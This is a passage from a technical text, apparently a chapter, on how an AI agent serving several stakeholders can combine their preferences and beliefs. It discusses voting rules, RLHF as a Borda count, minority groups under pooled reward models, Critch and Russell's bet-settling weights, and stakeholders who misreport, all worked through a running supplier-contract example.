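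Most research since then has relaxed the independence condition, which leaves many possible rules. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine rank them B, C, A; four rank them C, A, B; and two rank them C, B, A. Three respectable voting rules elect three different winners:

- **Borda count** gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
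- **Instant runoff** eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C. A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.
- **Ranked pairs** looks at the head-to-head results, which form a cycle, and drops the narrowest victory (A over B). This leaves B ahead of C and C ahead of A, so B wins.

Arrow's theorem still applies to rankings produced by rubrics, because suitable criterion weights let a stakeholder rank the three contract drafts in any of the six possible orders. The equal-weight sum gives a complete ranking without cycles, respects unanimity and has no dictator, so it must violate independence. If the product team's total for C were 0.79 instead of 0.86, each stakeholder's ranking would stay the same, but C's sum would fall to 1.89 and A would win.

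The sum can do this because it uses the size of each difference as well as its direction. But the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's conclusion still holds for utilities if rescaling one person's numbers must leave the group's ranking unchanged. To avoid that conclusion, the manager has to claim that 0.1 on counsel's scale matters as much as 0.1 on the product team's.

### Whether two people's scores are comparable

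Stakeholders' scores are not comparable just because each stakeholder's criterion weights sum to 1. That only ensures that a perfect draft scores 1 for everyone and a draft that fails every criterion scores 0. The difference between those scores might mean a cancelled launch for the product team but a small overspend for finance. The weights sum to 1 even for someone who hardly cares about the contract.

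Other ways of putting people's preferences on a common scale are just as easy to defend. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people and, in one of its models, assumes that each person's utilities for the available options sum to 1. Another common method gives each person's favourite option 1 and their least favourite 0. The table shows the three stakeholders' combined score for each contract draft under each scale.

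| Scale | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Criterion weights sum to 1 | 1.900 | 1.660 | **1.960** |
| Each stakeholder's totals sum to 1 | 1.030 | 0.896 | **1.074** |
| Favourite draft 1, least favourite 0 | **1.360** | 1.357 | 1.167 |

On the last scale, C drops from first to last. Finance's totals differ by at most 0.12 and the product team's by 0.50, but this scale stretches both ranges to the same length. It also makes the outcome depend on drafts that nobody chooses. A wins when B is included, but C would beat A by 2 to 1 if the workers had never written B.

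The egalitarian rule and Nash welfare need comparisons of a different kind. The egalitarian rule compares levels, so adding 0.05 to all of counsel's totals changes the egalitarian choice from A to C. Multiplying all of one person's totals by the same positive number doesn't change the Nash welfare ranking, but the ranking does depend on what counts as zero. If having no contract is worth 0.30 to counsel and we measure counsel's gains from 0.30, A's product is 0.150 and C's is 0.103, so Nash welfare selects A.

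The manager could try to put the stakeholders' preferences on a common scale by asking how much budget each would give up to get their favourite draft. This is a reasonable start inside a company, but a department with a large budget can afford to name a higher figure. Alternatively, someone with authority over all three stakeholders could set the principal weights openly. That requires judging whose concerns matter more, a judgment that is harder to notice when it is made through a scaling convention.

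### What happens when training pools everyone's preferences

Ordinary preference training skips the question. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns a score *r* for each output so that the probability of preferring *y* to *z* is

P(*y* preferred to *z*) = *σ*(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))

where *σ* is the function from the section on elicitation that turns a difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The model does not know who made each comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information *hidden context*, and they prove that the reward model then ranks outputs by their Borda count. This is the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the output to another one.

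Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When the reward model fits the data as well as possible, each output satisfies

Borda(*y*) = average over *z* of *σ*(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))

The right-hand side rises with *r*(*y*), so an output with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can assign any score to each output.

If counsel, finance and the product team each compare the three drafts, every draft wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one-third with the other. All three Borda counts are 0.5, so the drafts get equal rewards, as they would if nobody had a preference. If the product team then sends a second annotator who agrees with the first, C's count rises to 0.625 and C wins. Each department's principal weight is now set by how many annotators it sends, although nobody chose that rule.

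Borda counts also don't measure how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises college applicants in the United States. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Suppose 80% of customers lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10. On average, customers gain 1.2 units, yet the information loses 80% of its comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utility from such comparisons, however many there are. They also point out that giving extreme preferences less influence can be good, because following the few people with the strongest views may be dangerous.

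A Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other option head-to-head, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes. Suppose three people rank three drafts in the order X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each rival by three votes to two, but its Borda count is 0.6 and Y's is 0.7, so Y wins. The paper argues more broadly that every training objective based on preferences contains a voting rule, whether or not its designers chose one.

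A further problem specific to language models is that workers often produce near-copies of the same answer, which can change the result. If a worker adds a near-copy of draft B to the three-way tie, A's Borda count rises to 0.56 and C's falls to 0.44, because A usually beats B and C usually loses to B. One repair that Halpern and colleagues describe is to give less weight to outputs that resemble many others, but someone still has to define how similar two contracts are.

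The other problem is that a reward model that is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two outputs in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees about them. The model has to fit all the comparisons with one set of weights, and it may get the unanimous pair wrong in order to fit the rest. A single rubric fitted to everyone's comparisons is a model of this kind. A manager that keeps a separate rubric for each stakeholder and adds the totals avoids the problem, as long as each rubric ranks the drafts correctly for its own stakeholder.

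### Outvoted minorities

Pooling is especially hard on small groups with unusual preferences. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a lower limit on how far the parameters of a single reward model must be from those that would suit a particular group:

mismatch ≥ *ε*(1 − *η*) / (4*D*)

Here *η* is the group's share of the data, *ε* measures how distinctive its preferences are, and *D* is a limit on the size of the features. The smaller and more distinctive the group, the larger the mismatch must be.

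In their experiments, GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with different tastes. The table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices on test data.

| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even at 2:1, the model predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss would.

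Chakraborty and colleagues propose sorting users into groups by their choices, training one reward model per group, and then improving the language model for whichever group it currently serves worst. In one test, the resulting model's responses beat the original model's 57.8% of the time by one group's standards and 55.6% by the other's. Training with a single reward model gave 56.0% and 45.0% when the two groups' data were in a 10:1 ratio, and 55.9% and 52.6% when the data were balanced. The new method seems to have had balanced data, so the balanced result is the fairer comparison, and the difference there is small for a test with only 50 prompts. The experiments are better evidence that pooling preferences serves minorities badly than that improving the model for the worst-served group is the best remedy.

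### Methods that keep the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each output instead of a single one. They tested it on data in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. In one version of the model, the output itself explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. The drop showed that the two sets of judgments conflicted, although nobody had labelled the conflict in the data.

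They then ranked responses by the bottom of the predicted range, which penalises responses that some annotators would strongly dislike. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the best cautious version. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. When the predicted range of scores is wide, a manager could show the draft to people before sending it.

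Since a cycle has no winner, another approach is to choose at random. A *maximal lottery* assigns probabilities to the outputs so that, on average, no other lottery would win a majority against it. In the contract cycle, each draft gets a one-third chance. If one draft beat all the others, it would always be chosen. *Nash learning from human feedback* trains a language model towards such a lottery by having it compete against versions of itself.

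Halpern and colleagues prove a bound on this method's *distortion*, which is the highest average utility anyone could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. Let *η* now measure how reliably people choose the output they like better. When *η* is large, the distortion of ordinary reward learning can reach at least about *η*. For maximal lotteries it is at most about *η*/2, and no other method that uses only anonymous comparisons of this kind can guarantee less. Distortion can be higher when people are more reliable because their mistakes contain information about how strong their preferences are. People make more mistakes between options they value almost equally, whereas perfectly reliable answers show only the order of their preferences.

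A lottery makes more sense for a chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times than for a company signing one contract. The product team would have a one-in-three chance of getting draft B, which it ranks last by a wide margin, and it may be unhappy with that result even if the draw was fair.

Collecting more information about each person's preferences helps more than using a cleverer aggregation rule. According to the survey, a developer with one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two outputs from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify how common each type of preference is, and the developer can then apply any aggregation rule. A 2025 method fits several reward models whose combined choices reproduce the split among annotators. A manager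 with a named rubric for each stakeholder already has more information than any of these methods provides, but loses that advantage if it merges the rubrics.

### Deliberation among simulated stakeholders

A manager might have language models play the stakeholders, discuss the weights, and agree on a set to use, instead of applying a formula. Discussion between three simulated clinic roles could erase the differences between them (see the section on elicitation). The October 2026 study by Boresta and colleagues measures how often this happened.

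Their measure is the weight an agent gives to its own role's criterion, minus the average weight the other two agents give to that criterion. In the contract example, counsel's score for compliance would be 0.7 − (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55. With three roles and four descriptions of the clinic's situation, the study has 12 scores. The table shows how many were clearly positive, meaning the role had kept its priority, and how many were clearly negative.

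| Procedure | Priority kept | Unclear | Priority reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before any discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents exchange ratings | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Agents exchange ratings and arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Mechanical averaging | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Mechanical averaging moves each agent's ratings 35% of the way towards the group's mean in every round, so after three rounds about 27% of the original distance remains. Its perfect result is expected, because this method always keeps the agents in the same order. It does show that people's positions can move closer together while it remains clear who wanted what.

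Discussion did not reliably produce agreement either. When the clinic faced a lot of overtime, the spread of the agents' weights roughly doubled, from 0.022 to 0.045 after they exchanged ratings and 0.043 after they also exchanged arguments, even though the agents had lost their roles' priorities. They also became less responsive to the facts. Before the discussion, longer waits raised the importance the agents gave to waiting time by 0.59 points on a nine-point scale. Afterwards the increase was 0.29 points with ratings alone and 0.19 with arguments as well. In the later rounds, 96% of the arguments referred to another agent's earlier argument, but in the clinics with long waits only 9% mentioned the average waiting time.

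These results come from one small model and ten invented clinics, and a stronger model might stay in its role more consistently. Until someone shows that it does, a manager has no good reason to replace three separate rubrics with the outcome of a simulated meeting.

Averaging rubrics can hide disagreement between stakeholders. The average of the three contract rubrics weights compliance at 0.33, low cost at 0.37 and speed at 0.30. Because the stakeholders share the same verifier scores, this rubric gives the same ranking as adding their totals, and it picks C. But it looks like the rubric of one person with no strong views, and it doesn't show that counsel ranks C last.

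Boresta and colleagues also compared schedules based on average weights with schedules designed to do as well as possible under the worst plausible weights. The two methods produced different schedules in 10 of 16 cases. In one case, the average-weight schedule had 50 minutes of waiting, 15 of idle time and 6 of overtime, while the worst-case schedule had 23, 25 and 16. The worst-case schedule was 3.2% worse under the average weights, but its worst case was 4.4% better. A manager could run both calculations with little computation, and the exact weights matter less when both lead to the same draft.

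### Aggregate, agree on norms, or let people decide

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory to choose their aggregation rules deliberately. Somebody already decides whose judgments to collect, in what form, and how to combine them, often without much thought. Researchers have studied the possible rules for decades and know the trade-offs of each. Conitzer and colleagues expect a principled choice to be fairer, win broader acceptance, and give more accurate answers to factual questions.

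People who disagree about the drafts will also disagree about the rule for combining their rubrics. Once the totals are known, counsel has every reason to argue for protecting the worst-off, which selects A, and the product team has every reason to argue for the sum, which selects C. No theorem settles this dispute, because every rule gives up something. The company can sensibly choose its rule before the workers write any drafts, when nobody knows whom it will favour. This solution is more convincing for a manager that will handle hundreds of contracts than for a single contract on which everyone's position is already obvious. The company would still need protection against stakeholders who misreport their preferences, which a later section covers.

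Tan and colleagues would give up aggregation as the goal. In their view, a sum of stated preferences may not reflect people's welfare or what is morally acceptable, and maximising it is intractable and rewards people for misreporting their preferences. They propose instead the agreed standard of conduct mentioned in the previous section. This approach is *contractualist*, meaning that it rests on norms that people with different interests could all accept. For instance, counsel, finance and the product team might agree that no contract may score below 0.5 on compliance. That excludes C, and A then beats B on the sum, the lowest total, the product and a majority vote, so they can choose A without comparing counsel's losses with the product team's.

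But the product team can see that this limit excludes its favourite draft and may refuse to accept it. If norms require everyone's consent, anyone happy with the status quo can block them. Norms can also conflict. Halpern and colleagues observe that writing a constitution for an AI system already involves aggregation, since someone has to combine people's views about which principles to include and use discretion when those principles conflict. A contractualist can answer that people often accept limits and procedures even when they rank the outcomes differently. Tan and colleagues also want different standards for different systems, so only the people affected by this manager would have to agree. That makes agreement more likely but doesn't guarantee it. They offer their proposal as a research agenda, not a decisive argument. Norms seem most useful for narrowing the options before a rule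 chooses among the rest.

The manager could also show the stakeholders where they disagree and leave the decision to them. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) want AI to help people deliberate, so that institutions and AI systems act on considered judgments. They concede that turning many people's wishes into a single decision still requires an aggregation function, and they don't recommend one. If the three stakeholders still disagree after discussion, they need a vote or a superior who can decide. The stakeholders also won't want to meet about every choice the manager makes.

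Unlike a rule, a discussion can change the options. Suppose the product team explains that it needs only the first shipment quickly, and counsel agrees to looser terms for that shipment alone. The workers then write a new draft, D, which scores 0.70 on compliance, 0.65 on low cost and 0.75 on speed.

| Draft | Counsel | Finance | Product team | Sum | Lowest total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 1.90 | 0.54 |
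| C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 1.96 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.695 | 0.67 | 0.725 | **2.09** | **0.67** |

Draft D is nobody's favourite, but it has the highest sum, the highest product and the highest lowest total, and it beats each of the other drafts in a majority vote, so the manager no longer has to decide which rule is right. Such a compromise will not always exist, and looking for one takes the stakeholders' time. To save that time, the manager can consult them only when reasonable rules lead to different drafts, as they did with A and C.

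## Principals who expect different things to happen

Principals can disagree about facts as well as priorities. A product team may expect strong demand for its product while finance expects weak demand. Harsanyi's argument for fixed principal weights does not cover factual disagreements. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) allows for them and proves that a Pareto-optimal agent must then shift weight toward the principals whose predictions come true.

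### Betting on a cake

In their example, a robot will divide a cake between its two principals, Alice and Bob. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green.

If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. They could instead tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Before anyone sees the cake, each expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 from this policy, which is in effect a bet, so both prefer it to splitting.

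A robot with fixed weights cannot give both Alice and Bob an expected utility of 27. Suppose it gives Alice's utility a weight of *r* and Bob's a weight of 1 − *r*, looks at the cake, and maximises the weighted sum. Whatever the cake's colour, giving all of it to Alice scores 30*r*, splitting it scores 20, and giving all of it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*).

| Alice's weight *r* | Robot's choice | Alice expects | Bob expects |
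|---|---|---:|---:|
| Below 1/3 | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Split | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

At exactly 1/3, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to Bob, so the robot could choose between them based on the colour. But Alice would never get more than half, so she could expect 20 at most. At exactly 2/3, Bob has the same limit.

### The theorem

Critch and Russell describe each principal's view of the job as a separate decision problem, with that principal's own probabilities and utility function. A Pareto-optimal agent always chooses the action *α* that maximises

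*w*₁ · P₁(*o* | do(*a*)) · E₁[*U*₁ | *h*, *α*] + *w*₂ · P₂(*o* | do(*a*)) · E₂[*U*₂ | *h*, *α*]

where

- *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the starting principal weights;
- *o* is everything the agent has observed so far, *a* is its past actions, and *h* is the two together;
- P₁(*o* | do(*a*)) is the probability that principal 1 gave in advance to those observations, if the agent took those actions;
- E₁[*U*₁ | *h*, *α*] is the utility that principal 1 would now expect from the action.

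The agent multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal assigned to what has happened. It uses each principal's own beliefs to estimate how good an action is for that principal. Every Pareto-optimal policy fits this formula for some pair of starting weights, and any policy that fits it with both weights positive is Pareto-optimal.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. These become 0.9 and 0.1 when rescaled to sum to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, compared with 20 for splitting it, so the robot settles the bet in her favour. If each had been only 60% sure, the whole cake would have scored 18 and the robot would have split it. Alice and Bob would have wanted that too, since each would have expected only 18 from the bet.

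When two principals share the same beliefs, they assign the same probability to every observation. The agent then multiplies both principals' weights by the same number, so the ratio between the weights never changes. Harsanyi's fixed weights are therefore a special case.

Like Harsanyi's theorem, this result does not determine the starting weights. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, leaves the principals to bargain over them. Each principal will refuse a deal that looks worse to it than having no shared agent.

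### One problem chosen by a coin

The proof has two steps. First, the agent may choose a whole policy at random before it starts. If one policy gives the principals expected utilities of (30, 0) and another gives (0, 30), a fair coin toss between them gives (15, 15). The achievable pairs therefore form a convex shape, and every point on its Pareto-optimal edge maximises some weighted sum *w*₁E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂E₂[*U*₂].

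Second, this sum is also the expected utility in a single, invented decision problem. A hidden coin lands on 1 with probability *w*₁ and on 2 with probability *w*₂. If it lands on 1, the world works as principal 1 believes and the agent's goal is principal 1's utility. If it lands on 2, both come from principal 2. An agent that solves this problem uses its observations to update its belief about the coin. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each side is proportional to

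*w*ⱼ · P*ⱼ*(*o* | do(*a*))

which is the shifted weight in the theorem.

The proof also shows that fixed weights work if the agent applies them once, in advance, to complete policies, but fail if it applies them again after seeing the cake. With equal weights, the cake bet scores 27 in advance and splitting scores 20. After the agent sees the cake, splitting still scores 20 but giving the whole cake to either person scores 15, so the agent would split it instead of honoring the bet.

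### Two forecasts of demand

Suppose finance and the product team are the only principals for the supplier contract and start with equal weights. The manager will choose a draft after two weeks of advance orders. The product team thinks each week has an 80% chance of meeting the sales target, and finance thinks 40%. For simplicity, assume that neither changes its forecast after the first week and that demand does not affect how much either values a draft.

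| Advance orders | Product team's probability | Finance's probability | Product team's new weight | Draft chosen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Both weeks meet the target | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 | C |
| Only one week does | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.40 | C |
| Neither week does | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.10 | B |

The manager chooses C, the product team's favourite, unless the team's weight falls below 1/6. After two bad weeks the weight is 0.10, so the manager switches to B, finance's favourite. If the drafts' value did depend on later demand, the manager would calculate each principal's totals from that principal's own forecast.

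This policy appeals to both departments because each thinks the other is making a bad bet. Suppose they would otherwise draw lots, with a 20% chance of B and an 80% chance of C. The product team expects 0.76 from the lottery and 0.84 from the policy, because it thinks two bad weeks are very unlikely. Finance expects 0.62 from the lottery and 0.636 from the policy, because it thinks two bad weeks are quite likely.

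### Negotiable reinforcement learning

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) builds a small agent of this kind and places it on a grid representing a frozen lake. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that it has a 20% chance of slipping in an unintended direction on each move.

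In the first experiment, every move succeeded. The agent set off towards goal 2, but after eight moves it turned and went to goal 1. Each success multiplied the ratio of principal 2's weight to principal 1's by 0.8, so by then the ratio had fallen to about 17% of its starting value.

In the second experiment, the lake was slippery and the first move slipped. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero immediately, and no later observation could restore it. A stakeholder who says "that will never happen" could lose all influence over a real manager in the same way. The manager could guard against this by giving the event a probability of, say, 1% instead of zero.

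Desai and colleagues also estimated how much future reward the losing principal would expect at each point. In the first experiment, principal 2's estimate stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. They point out that a principal in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating.

The experiments illustrate the theorem but don't test how people would react to such an agent. The agent calculated its policy from the two principals' models instead of learning it from rewards, so a conference reviewer objected to the term "reinforcement learning" in the framework's name.

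### Known beliefs and binding agreements

The theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot do this if they start from the same prior probabilities and their current beliefs are common knowledge. Critch argued in an interview with Filan (2020) that real people don't come close to meeting either condition. They have different backgrounds, and when they seem to disagree about a fact, they often mean different things by the same word.

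Many disagreements at work come from information that only one side has. If the product team has seen a large order that finance has not, finance would probably change its forecast if told. Settling a bet between them would reward the product team for keeping the order to itself. Critch's 2017 paper lists the exchange of information as an unsolved problem and suggests that a principal might give up some weight in return for information.

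A manager would also need the principals' beliefs as numbers. One reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely enough, or would want to, and added that people often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else (NIPS, 2018).

Critch and Russell acknowledge that their approach helps negotiations only if the principals remain willing to uphold the agreement after the bets are settled. Once the robot sees a red cake, for example, Bob would much rather split it than honour the bet. Similarly, the product team could appeal to a senior manager after two bad weeks, and finance, expecting this, might never agree to the bet.

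Critch told Filan that the theorem was not a recommendation. Its appeal is that a deal is more likely to go ahead if it looks better to everyone in advance. This matters most when the alternative is conflict, such as two nations racing to build rival AI systems. The drawback is that it is unfair to people who held mistaken beliefs, since an agent that runs for a long time could reduce their influence at every step. Filan replied that stock markets also reward better predictions and seem fairly stable. Critch answered that many people object to how markets concentrate wealth, citing Occupy Wall Street. At the time, Critch knew of scattered interest in the result but not much follow-up work.

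### Spurious unanimity

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (written in 1997), argues that agreement has no moral force when people have contradictory reasons for it. If he is right, the robot may not be justified in carrying out the bet just because Alice and Bob both want it.

In Mongin's example, an international organisation will pay for a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour if the poor country's people want it. One group expects the bridge to end the old way of life and welcomes that. The other wants to preserve the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but for conflicting reasons. Mongin concludes that their agreement gives the organisation no reason for or against building it.

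The cake bet has the same flaw. Alice and Bob each expect 27, or 54 in total, but one of them will get 30 and the other 0, whatever the colour. Splitting the cake would give them 40 in total.

One response is to distinguish bets from other deals between people who disagree. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) counts a change as an improvement only if everyone involved prefers it and there is some single belief under which they would all still prefer it. The cake bet fails this test because Alice gains from it only if the chance of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. The contract policy also fails, because compared with the lottery, the product team gains only if the chance of two bad weeks is below 20%, and finance only if it is above 20%.

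A deal that shares risk can pass this test. In another example from Gilboa and colleagues, Agnes is 90% sure that her start-up will succeed but won't risk her own money. Barry puts the chance at only 30% but is willing to invest $1 million for half of a possible $10 million profit. If both put the chance at 90%, they would still want the deal, so it does not depend on their disagreement. In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014) propose a stricter test, which requires everyone to prefer the change under each person's beliefs. Agnes and Barry's deal also passes that test.

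Another response is to combine beliefs and preferences separately. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* derives this approach from a rule that respects unanimous preferences only under beliefs that society considers reasonable. If the robot averaged Alice's and Bob's forecasts, it would put the chance of red at 50%. The bet would then be worth 15 to each of them, and if the robot gave them equal weight, it would split the cake.

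This seems the better default for a manager inside a company. If finance has the better record of predicting demand, the manager should rely more on finance's forecasts, but that is no reason to care less about the product team's deadlines. The drawback is that both departments may turn down a shared policy they would have preferred in advance. This drawback is more serious for principals who can easily leave the arrangement than for departments of the same company.

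Economists have known since 1979 that these aims conflict. As *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts, if a group's decision-maker must have one set of probabilities and one utility function, respecting every unanimous preference leads to dictatorship when people's beliefs differ. Critch and Russell's agent escapes this result because the hidden coin ties each principal's beliefs to that principal's wishes, so the agent never separates probabilities from utilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that even when everyone accepts the same set of plausible beliefs, one version of the unanimity principle can still clash with respect for people's tastes.

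Agreement on an aggregation rule can be spurious too. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes supporters and opponents of an amendment who all back a two-thirds voting rule because each side believes more than two-thirds of voters share its view. Choosing a rule before the workers write any drafts therefore isn't enough to make the rule fair. The manager should also ask each department what outcome it expects from the rule.

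Even unanimous forecasts can mislead a manager that does not ask for the evidence behind them. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn of mostly black balls and a few white ones, look at it privately, and put it back. Both say that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Each must therefore have drawn a white ball and expected the other to have drawn a black one. An observer can infer that they drew two white balls, an even number, although both people called that unlikely.

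## Stakeholders who misreport their preferences

A manager's only principal has no reason to lie about what they want, because the manager would then serve the wrong preferences. When several principals share a manager, one of them can get a better outcome by lying.

If the manager adds the totals from the three contract rubrics and all three stakeholders report honestly, it keeps draft C, which counsel ranks last. Counsel can prevent this by claiming to care only about compliance. The product team can respond by claiming to care only about speed, and finance by claiming to care only about cost.

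| Reported rubrics | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All honest | 1.90 | 1.66 | **1.96** |
| Counsel exaggerates | **2.02** | 1.66 | 1.86 |
| Counsel and product team exaggerate | 1.98 | 1.50 | **2.00** |
| All three exaggerate | 1.90 | 1.60 | **2.00** |

Counsel's lie raises its true score from 0.50 to 0.78. When the product team exaggerates in response, its own true score recovers from 0.54 to 0.86. Once all three departments exaggerate, the combined rubric weights every criterion equally, no matter how strongly each department feels about its favourite.

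The manager ends up with the same draft as under honest reporting, but it no longer has an accurate rubric for any stakeholder. A worker that follows counsel's false rubric would accept any price and any delay for a slightly safer contract, which counsel doesn't want either.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that very few rules have this property. Their theorem has three conditions:

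- The rule picks a single winner without using chance.
- At least three options can win.
- People may rank the options in any order.

Under these conditions, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite always wins.

Under the Borda count, voters can change the winner by misreporting their rankings. In the earlier example with 23 voters, C won with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Nine voters rank B first, C second and A third. If two of them falsely put C last, C falls to 23 points, A rises to 22, and B wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that annotators can have the same incentive to misreport in ordinary preference training, because training on pooled comparisons amounts to a Borda count.

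Asking for criterion weights instead of rankings doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. Gibbard's version of the theorem covers any procedure in which people's choices determine the outcome, so it applies to rubrics, interview answers, edits and demonstrations. In 1978 he extended it to procedures that use chance, showing that every strategyproof one is a random mixture of procedures in which either one person chooses from a menu or only two outcomes are possible. One example is drawing a principal at random and keeping that person's favourite draft.

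The theorem proves that somebody could gain from lying in some situation, but not that such situations are common or easy to recognise. To gain from lying, a stakeholder usually needs a good idea of what the others will report, which departments of the same company often have.

### Learning from several people's demonstrations

In an *assistance game*, a robot acts for a person and has to learn that person's reward function from their behaviour. Both want the same result, so the person has an incentive to teach the robot honestly. Fickinger and colleagues study the *multi-principal assistance game*, in which the robot serves several people with different private reward functions and tries to maximise, for example, the sum of their rewards.

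In one version, each person first demonstrates the task. The robot infers everyone's rewards from the demonstrations and then acts for the group. A person's total utility is

*α* · (value of their own demonstrations) + (1 − *α*) · (value of the robot's actions)

When *α* is small enough, Gibbard's theorem applies. If the robot chooses without randomness, the only methods that give everyone a best strategy regardless of what others do are dictatorships and methods limited to two outcomes. A manager that watches each department negotiate one contract and then handles hundreds itself is close to the small-*α* case.

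A common way to learn from demonstrations is to match their average. Suppose counsel wants the workers to spend 60% of their time on compliance checks, and finance demonstrates 20%. Counsel can demonstrate 100% to bring the average to 60%. In a follow-up paper later in 2020, Fickinger and colleagues proved that a computer can find the best false demonstration quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation does little to prevent misreporting.

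### Making people act for themselves first

People who lie about their preferences lose reward when they have to live with the choices they demonstrate. Fickinger and colleagues analyse this with a *bandit* problem, a repeated choice among options with different rewards. Each person chooses an option *T* times and receives its reward each time. The robot sees the choices but not the rewards, and then makes one choice for everybody.

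Let *R* be a person's reward from their favourite option and Δ the gap between that and their next best. Someone who picks their favourite on less than a share *γ* of their turns loses more than (1 − *γ*)*T*Δ. The robot's single choice can be worth at most *R* to them, so being truthful is better if

*T* > *R* / ((1 − *γ*)Δ)

If the contract totals are the rewards and *γ* is 0.9, the product team needs 27 turns, counsel 44 and finance 71. Finance needs the most because it values its two best drafts almost equally, so it loses little by pretending to prefer its second choice.

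Fewer turns are enough if the robot treats each person's most frequent choice as a vote and picks the option with the most votes. To change their vote, a liar has to give up their favourite on about half of their turns. Honesty is everyone's best strategy if *T* exceeds 2*C*/*ε*, where *C* is an upper limit on anyone's reward and *ε* is a lower limit on anyone's gap. For the contract figures, this requires about 18 turns each. The rule has no dictator and allows more than two outcomes, but Gibbard's theorem does not apply because the demonstrations now have consequences of their own.

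The follow-up by Fickinger and colleagues gives a bound that holds for any learning method. If people care *β* times as much about the results of their own work as about the robot's, honesty is best for everyone when *β* is greater than the largest possible reward divided by the smallest gap, which is 0.86 / 0.10 = 8.6 for the contract figures. A smaller *β* still reduces the incentive to lie. In a majority-style vote with three people and three options, a third of a person's possible preferences give them a reason to lie in some situation if they don't care about the results of their own work. This falls to a ninth if they care about those results as much as the robot's.

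Even when people choose honestly, their choices may not reveal which option has the highest total value. Suppose two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose it. The researchers propose a robot that grants each person each option only once, so that people work through the options in order of preference. With *M* options, the best possible total can still exceed the robot's total by a factor that grows in proportion to √(*M* log *M*).

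A company could apply this idea by learning each department's weights from contracts that the department negotiated and paid for itself. Contracts made before anyone knew a manager would study them are especially useful, since nobody had a reason to distort them. Even these contracts can mislead for the innocent reasons described in the section on elicitation.

### Charging for influence

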